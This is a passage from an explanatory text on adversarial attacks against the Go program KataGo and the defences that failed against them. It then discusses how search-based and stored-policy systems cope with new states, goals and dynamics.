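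### Attempts to defend KataGo

KataGo's developers responded in December 2022 by starting 0.08% of its training games from positions with rings. By May 2023 a new network, using only 32 visits, won all 50 test games against the original adversary. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary further against the improved networks. It won 47% of games against the May 2023 network when the network used 4,096 visits, and 17.5% of 40 games when it used 100,000.

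Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested three defences in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* The first was to use later versions of KataGo, which had trained on more positions with rings. The second was to run nine rounds of their own training, in each of which KataGo learned to beat the current adversary and the adversary then looked for a new attack. The third was to train a Go program that used a transformer, because KataGo's developer had suggested that KataGo's convolutional network might be at fault. Convolutional networks pass information between neighbouring points, and KataGo's might have learned a local method of judging groups that fails on large rings.

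They trained new adversaries against each defended network:

| Defended network | Visits per move | Won by a new adversary |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | 512 | 91% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | 512 | 81% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | 65,536 | 42% |
| Transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

The rows show results from several adversaries, so they do not measure the effect of search alone. The adversary that won 81% of games against the nine-round network won only 4% when KataGo had 4,096 visits. A different adversary still won 42% at 65,536 visits.

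All but one of these attacks use a ring. The exception, which won 91% of its games, gets KataGo to give away two stones to set up a capture of one, but the rules forbid that capture because it would repeat an earlier position. This attack weakens faster than the others as KataGo searches more, probably because its consequences appear within a few moves.

The attacks with rings differ in details such as the ring's size and the stones inside it. People find the variations about equally easy to handle, but what the networks learned about one did not carry over reliably to others. The transformer's failure suggests that the cause is not a particular type of network. Tseng and colleagues think KataGo's training is a more likely cause, because a program that only plays itself never faces an opponent that plays differently.

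In the peer-reviewed version, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2025) again conclude that none of the defences withstands an adversary trained to defeat it. They also find that defending against any fixed adversary takes little computation. Training KataGo against a much larger collection of attacks might therefore make it safe, but in their training, finding new attacks took 18 times as much computation as learning to resist them.

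Enough generated data might close the gap, as Millidge's critic argued, but even very large amounts may leave important cases uncovered. KataGo produced most of its own training data, using the equivalent of more than 15,000 days on a single powerful processor, and the data still left out a kind of position that amateurs can learn to handle.

An adversary doesn't need to search to beat a program that does. One adversary trained against the nine-round network still won 13% of its games when it played directly from its own network.

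### New states, new goals and new dynamics

Whether search helps in a new situation depends on what has changed:

| Change | What a stored policy needs | What a search program needs |
|---|---|---|
| New state: an unfamiliar situation, with the same goal and the same effects of actions | An entry for it, or learning that carries over | Correct judgement of the outcomes that the search reaches |
| New goal: a different score for the same outcomes | New entries or retraining, unless the goal is one of its inputs | The new objective, and new estimates if it relies on learned ones |
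| New dynamics: the same actions have different effects | New entries or retraining, unless the change is one of its inputs | A corrected world model |

A new state is necessarily off distribution, but a change in an outcome's value or an action's effect can cause failures on familiar inputs. When a rat's food becomes unattractive, the box and the lever look the same as before. Similarly, a controller whose actuator has been reversed can fail at an ordinary distance from the target. Testing a system only on unfamiliar inputs would miss both problems.

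When the lunar lander encounters a red crater and a blue pad, the state is new, but its designers' goal and the effect of its thrusters are unchanged. Adding search would not help without the right objective, since a program that searched for the best way to reach red ground would also land in the crater.

Search normally adapts better to a new goal, because a program with a separate objective can keep searching after that objective is replaced. This helps less in a hybrid such as KataGo, where a neural network guides the search. If the new goal were to keep as many of its stones as possible in the corners, the search program could apply that objective to the positions it reached, but the network's estimates of who will win would be a poor guide to which lines to explore.

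The same physical event can be a new state for one system and a change in dynamics for another. For a grid program that reads a map, a new wall is a new state, because the map shows it and the program already skips walled cells. For a program written for an open grid, the wall changes the dynamics, because moving east from a certain cell no longer works. Similarly, a controller that receives the actuator's strength b as an input can treat a reversed actuator as another state. Designers can therefore turn a change of goal or dynamics into a new state by adding an input for it, but the stored policy then has to cover many more cases.

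An unfamiliar opponent is harder to classify, because what follows from a move in a game depends partly on the other player. KataGo's adversary might therefore seem to change the dynamics, but its main contribution was to bring about positions with rings. In the first defence against it, KataGo played itself from such positions and learned to beat the adversary without training against it, so the positions must have been a large part of the problem.
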